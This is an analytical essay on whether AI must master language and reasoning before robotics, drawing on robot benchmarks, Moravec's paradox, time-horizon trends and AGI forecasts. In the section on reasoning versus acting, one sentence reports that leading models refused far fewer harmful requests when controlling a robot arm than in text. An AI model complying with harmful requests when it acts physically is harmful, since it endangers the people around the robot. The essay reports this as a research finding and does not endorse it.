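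Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, cleans people's homes with humanoid robots that human pilots steer from its headquarters. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's experience as a customer. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

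For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the robot copies the pilot's movements. Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without help, and that Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. That is too few to show how often rare accidents happen. Even if none of 200 cleanings had flooded a bathroom, the true rate could be as high as about one in 67.

When the reporter booked, Tau was charging $30 for an hour with one robot, though it waived the charge for the disrupted first visit. The full price had to cover the pilot's time, the robot and its transport, so it is little evidence of whether robots can clean homes profitably. According to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), whose reporter also tried the service, Tau openly sets its price with data collection in mind. The company gets recordings from real homes, and customers get a cheap cleaning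 in return for letting strangers see into their homes through the robot's cameras.

Weave Robotics sells a stationary laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, that needs less human help because its job is narrower. It folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* reports that it can handle T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself, according to the company, but needs a remote operator for items such as trousers and pillowcases. Weave says the operator makes corrections lasting 5 to 10 seconds.

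If a one-hour load needs 20 corrections of 10 seconds, the operator works for 200 seconds and could in principle look after 18 robots, while an operator who steers a robot throughout a cleaning can look after only one. Companies that sell home robots could therefore inform customers better by reporting operator time per hour of robot work than by calling the robots "autonomous". Experts told CBS News in August that wider adoption of humanoids in homes would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

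## Whether each stage depends on the one before

In many accounts of AI progress, robots come last and everything before them is preparation. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, describes a typical sequence: developers first trained ever larger language models, then had models spend more computation on reasoning, and are now moving on to agents and robots. As history, this only has to get the dates right. As a guide to what AI will do next, it rests on three premises:

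1. Each stage requires the one before it, so no system could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without first mastering language, tools and reasoning.
2. The stages run from easy to hard, so whatever AI has not yet reached is the hardest part.
3. Progress at one stage predicts progress at the next, so better reasoning this year means better robots soon.

Any of these can be false while the others hold. For example, most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl, so crawling can be a good sign that a baby will soon walk even though it isn't necessary for walking.

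### Planning and acting without language

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and a search program uses those estimates to explore the next several moves. The system plans better than any human player in these games without processing any language.

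Action without language is even more common. Most factory robots have no language model, and animals hunt, build nests and make simple tools. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk on uneven ground after about twenty minutes of training, during which thousands of simulated copies practised in parallel.

These cases refute the premise that each stage requires the one before. Only robots that must do whatever household job they are given need language, mainly because people give their instructions in words. A cat can find the milk in an unfamiliar kitchen without language, but it can't follow spoken instructions about what to do with it.

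### What a language model adds to a robot

A weaker claim is that earlier stages help with later ones even if they aren't required. RT-2 is evidence for this because it could apply some of what it had learned from the web to objects in front of it. GPT-6 Astra is a more surprising case because it can control a robot without any training for that robot.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, where it briefly ranked first. At each turn, Astra received three camera views and the measured positions of two robot arms, and replied with a new target for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometric software converted the target into joint movements, with no trained robot model in between. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. The best of 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%.

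This table puts figures on Astra's uneven strengths by comparing it on six tasks with whichever specialised model did best at each:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange number tiles into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Claim a matching tile in a tile game | 0% | 90% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
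| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra often seemed to identify the right action but failed to carry it out. In the tile game, the researchers saw it choose the correct tile, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

The comparison also favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the researchers did not rerun the specialised models with that text. Astra's three-point lead could easily depend on this advantage.

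GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same controls. It already wrote fluently and used tools, so reaching those stages was not enough to control a robot. The experiment doesn't identify what else about Astra made the difference.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) suggests that practice with movements helps. The company's π0.6 models succeeded in about half their attempts and got 72% of the way through a task on average. An ordinary model of images and text, trained on the same tasks but without the earlier training on robot data, never succeeded and got only 9% of the way. The experiment measures how much the robot data added but not how much language added, because nobody ran the opposite version, with the robot data kept and the language training removed.

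The two kinds of training seem to complement each other. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a system in which Astra corrects the target and brings the gripper into a good position before the specialised model π0.5 takes over. This combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which Astra was a capable planner, but robot-specific models were better at carrying out the movements.

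### Moravec's paradox

The premise that the stages run from easy to hard makes more sense if "hard" means hard for machines, since any healthy adult can make coffee but almost none can prove a new theorem. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

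Moravec's explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection has refined those skills until we no longer notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We find it hard because we are still bad at it, not because it is intrinsically complicated. On this account, robots come last because evolution has had the most time to refine the skills they need.

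The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless.

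That selection alone could create the paradox. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Difficulty for people would not predict difficulty for AI. But if we ignored the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that people find hard would be easy for AI, and vice versa.

The popular order also differs from the historical one. A robot was handling hot metal parts at General Motors in 1961, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, both long before a computer could hold a general conversation. The sequence from language to robots appears only if one starts with language models and asks when they spread to other kinds of work.

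### Data and checking as the alternative explanation

If evolution doesn't set the order, the supply of training material might. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists four conditions that helped software agents improve quickly:

- The model can read the state of the system and act on it through text.
- Software can check the results.
- There is a great deal of existing data.
- Developers can cheaply copy the environment and reset it.

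Robots lack all four to some degree. OpenAI trained Codex, its early coding model, on code from 54 million public repositories. By contrast, 50 people on three continents spent twelve months recording about 350 hours of robot demonstrations for DROID, a well-known dataset, or about seven hours each. Robots also can't run a test to check some results, such as whether the coffee they made is good.

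Walking helps to decide between the two explanations. Animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years, so by Moravec's account it should be among the hardest skills. If the supply of training material matters more, walking should be one of the easier physical skills, because simulators model the motion of rigid bodies well and software can easily detect a fall. The robot that learned to walk in twenty minutes fits the second explanation much better. Legal argument is very recent in evolutionary terms, so by Moravec's account it should be easier. But Narayanan argues that AI can't master it the way it mastered chess, because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement also fits the second explanation.

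Walking also shows that how easy a task is for AI depends on the system. A small network with the right training can do what a much larger language model can't. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a simulated benchmark in which Astra solved none of the 11 tasks that involved walking or similar movement.

Evolution may still explain part of the shortage of data, because skills that it made automatic tend not to appear in text. Physical Intelligence says nobody writes online about how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how but can't describe it. The company collects robot data and promotes such data as essential, so it has an interest in this argument, but the failure of its baseline model lends the argument some support.

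The explanations lead to different expectations, because a shortage of data can end quickly, whereas a billion years of evolution is a fixed obstacle. Researchers used to cite computer vision as another example of Moravec's paradox, but according to Narayanan, people stopped mentioning it after neural networks running on graphics processors became much better at recognising objects around 2012.

### Five levels found in agents' failures

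An ordering can also come from evidence about where current systems fail. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, published in January, gave a dozen models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. The models could make as many tool calls as they liked. A language model graded the results with detailed rubrics written by people, and the researchers sorted the failures into five levels:

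1. **Tool use:** One model looked for customers with "gold" loyalty status by entering "gold" as a customer's identity number.
2. **Planning:** Two models entered a product's name where the software needed its code, instead of looking up the code first.
3. **Adaptability:** Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled without a space. They found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches.
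4. **Groundedness**, meaning keeping to the facts at hand: One model searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the current date as September 2025.
5. **Common sense:** A customer wrote that her name under her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account, when she was only identifying herself.

GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks, 61%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 completed 57%. Weaker models mostly failed at tool use and planning, and stronger ones at groundedness and common sense. All these models are now old, so the levels are more interesting than the scores.

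Ritchie and colleagues warn that development "is not strictly linear". The abilities overlap, strengthen one another and improve at the same time, and even the best models occasionally make basic mistakes with tools. The researchers recommend the hierarchy for diagnosing failures, a more modest use than predicting the order in which abilities must appear.

Failures at an early stage can also hide failures at a later one. An agent that fails to find a customer's record never gets far enough to misunderstand her message. Suppose two models would each misread 40% of customers, but the weak one fails at tool use on 60% of tasks and the strong one on 5%. The weak model would then fail at tool use on 60% of all tasks and at common sense on 16%. For the strong model, the figures would be 5% and 38%. Failures would seem to move up the hierarchy, although common sense had not changed and didn't depend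 on tool use. The study can't rule this out because it doesn't count the failures at each level, which it leaves for later work. It also covers only one kind of job, in an environment built by the researchers' own company, Surge AI.

### How far progress carries over

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) is the broadest test of whether progress in one kind of work accompanies progress in others. METR estimated time horizons from existing results on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, as many did, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own software tests, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

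In software, mathematics and science questions, the 50% horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a lag of less than two years.

In March 2025 the horizon for computer use was about two minutes. Doubling every four months would have taken it to about 32 minutes by July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. That model fully completed between 31% and 44% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, depending on which entry is right, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. With METR's usual slope, those rates imply a horizon of roughly 40 to 75 minutes, somewhat longer than the trend predicts. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, but computer use has certainly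 improved along with reasoning.

Driving improved much more slowly. The distance or time that Tesla's software could drive between failures doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it grows eightfold in five years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

One plausible reason is that the same general models write software, solve mathematics problems and operate computers, so a better model improves all three. Tesla's cars ran on different software, trained on different data. Tesla also doesn't represent the whole field well, since Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver. If so, progress in one kind of work carries over to another when the same system does both, whether or not they are adjacent stages.

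Even one model's abilities can improve at different speeds. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of question, which is two to three times slower than recent estimates for agents that can reason in writing. The paper's estimates are noisy because some categories contain few benchmarks.

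METR has since repeated its main conclusion, that growth is exponential in other areas too but from very different starting points. It still has no time horizon for household robots, and there may never be a good one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty in robotics. Turning a sock inside out takes a person a few seconds, but Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to do it. METR found a similar problem with video, where longer clips were hardly more difficult for models.

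Direct comparisons between reasoning and acting also give reason for doubt. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which models' scores on common tests of reasoning about physical scenes did not correspond to how well they controlled a robot. In another study, which tested simulated humanoids, the best model found the target object in 65% of episodes but completed the task in only 17%, mostly because it lost track of its own body. Six leading models also refused far fewer harmful requests when controlling a real robot arm (18%) than in text (72%).

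Astra's result on RoboDojo is the best evidence on the other side, because a large improvement in a general model did bring a large improvement in robot control. But the improvement was sudden, and extrapolating from GPT-5.5's success rate of 0.9% would not have predicted it.

### The case for starting with a body

Some researchers think the popular sequence is backwards. In their view, a system first needs contact with the world, or at least a good model of how it works, and without either, its language lacks real meaning.

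Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave the classic argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more symbols they don't understand. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from the ability to recognise through the senses what they refer to, and that other words can then build on those. A person who can recognise a horse and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one at first sight.

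The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the engineering case the same year in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Like Moravec, he noted that perceiving and moving took far longer to evolve than reasoning. He inferred that engineers should work in the same order, and built robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors directly to movement. One of them, Herbert, wandered around an office collecting empty drink cans with no central map or plan. Brooks argued that such a robot needs no detailed internal description of the world because it can sense its surroundings whenever it needs to.

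In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues proposed a sequence of five "world scopes": small collections of text, the text of the internet, sight and sound, physical action, and social life. They argued that nobody can learn a language from radio or television alone, because a learner also has to act, see what happens, and deal with other people. Language models of the time had reached the second scope, and more text would not take them to the third.

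Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers a world model more important than a body. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and a possible action. By chaining such predictions, a coffee robot could work out that reaching straight for the cup would knock over the jug, and choose another path before moving. LeCun thinks machines should learn this largely from video and other sensory data, and that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, around 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model.

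In September 2025 Brooks made a narrower argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips become very clumsy at tasks such as lighting a match. Robot companies were training humanoids mainly on video, which doesn't record touch. He therefore expected the robots to fail at skilled handling, however much video the companies collected.

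### How well the body-first view holds up

The strong version has failed as a claim about what systems can do. Language models learned to converse, use tools and prove theorems without a body. Harnad could reply that they still don't know what their words mean, but that dispute over understanding is separate from the question of which stage has to come first.

Mathematics is the least demanding test of the view, though, because its symbols get their roles from rules and a program can check each step. A defender of Bisk and colleagues would look instead at situations where text leaves out what everyone knows, such as Sarah Kim's message or the tower that Astra knocked over. Failures there are consistent with the view, but a shortage of data and automatic checks could also explain them, so they don't show which explanation is right.

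LeCun's count of bytes is weak evidence of how much sensory data a mind needs, because much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth still learn language and reason well. But blind children do have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so these objections don't affect the more general claim that some experience of the world is necessary.

His case for world models is stronger, and AlphaZero supports it. AlphaZero planned without language, but it needed a model because its search relied on the exact rules of each game. Later programs learned such a model. Chu and colleagues report that agents that try out actions in a learned model can match or beat agents without one, on tasks from video games to continuous control. But a useful model of a game or a website doesn't have to include gravity, and this work doesn't imply that the model must come before language.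 A language model that correctly predicts what happens when someone bumps a jug may already contain a crude world model.

Brooks's argument about touch has held up best. Cameras can't measure friction or force, and Astra did worst on tasks that required precise contact. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also calls touch data the scarcest kind. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't separate missing physical knowledge from poor vision or clumsy controls. Physical Intelligence also got robots with simple grippers to turn a key and spread peanut butter after a few hours of demonstrations per task. Half the attempts at such tasks failed, so the results don't refute Brooks, but they make "won't learn" look too strong.

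### What this does to forecasts

People who disagree about the order will draw different conclusions from the same news. If a model proves another famous theorem, someone who believes each stage prepares the next will expect capable robots sooner. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on data will ask whether the supply of robot data has changed. A follower of Brooks will hardly change their forecast.

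Forecasts also depend on whether the definition of AGI includes a body. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions that seem to isolate the effect of this requirement. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A single system must pass four tests, none of which requires a body. Two are a relatively easy Turing test and a test of working out what pronouns refer to. According to The Decoder, the other two are doing the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

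The other question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), includes among its criteria the robotic assembly of a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. One successful demonstration is enough, so a system can qualify without being reliable.

Two records of the Metaculus medians from July 2026 differ. In one, from Metaculus, the medians are 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. In the other, they are August 2028 and October 2032. The gap between the two systems is therefore a little over three years in the first record and a little over four in the second.

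| Forecast | Physical work in the definition | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | September 2027 or August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembling a model car | November 2030 or October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Mainly physical occupations left out | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Mainly physical occupations left out | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

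The Metaculus questions differ in more than robotics, so the gap between their dates isn't simply the time robots will need to catch up. The general system also has to pass a much harder Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the criteria, describes a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. Longterm Wiki lists two further requirements, high scores on the knowledge test MMLU and on the programming test APPS. Current models would probably have little trouble with those, but passing the long Turing test could take years on its own.

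One system also has to meet all the conditions, which makes the date later even if no single condition is very late. If the Turing test and the model car each have an independent 50% chance of success by 2030, the chance of both by then is 25%, so the median date for achieving both is after 2030.

The earlier date is also an unreliable starting point, because it depends on someone running a set of unfashionable tests on a single system and announcing the result. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weakly general system, but the question stayed open after that month passed. If it stayed open partly because of a lack of interest in tests such as Montezuma's Revenge, the gap between the two questions' dates is narrower than the gap in ability. Subtracting one median date from the other also doesn't give forecasters' median estimate of the time between the two milestones,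 which they weren't asked to estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), shows that having a body may matter little to the date of AGI. Its definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical occupations, so a system could qualify without being able to handle objects. Its dates are still well over a decade later than the one for the Metaculus question with the model car, when they should be earlier if robots were the main obstacle. But the institute asked different people and set a far stricter standard, which requires the system to outperform 90% of professionals in every included occupation.
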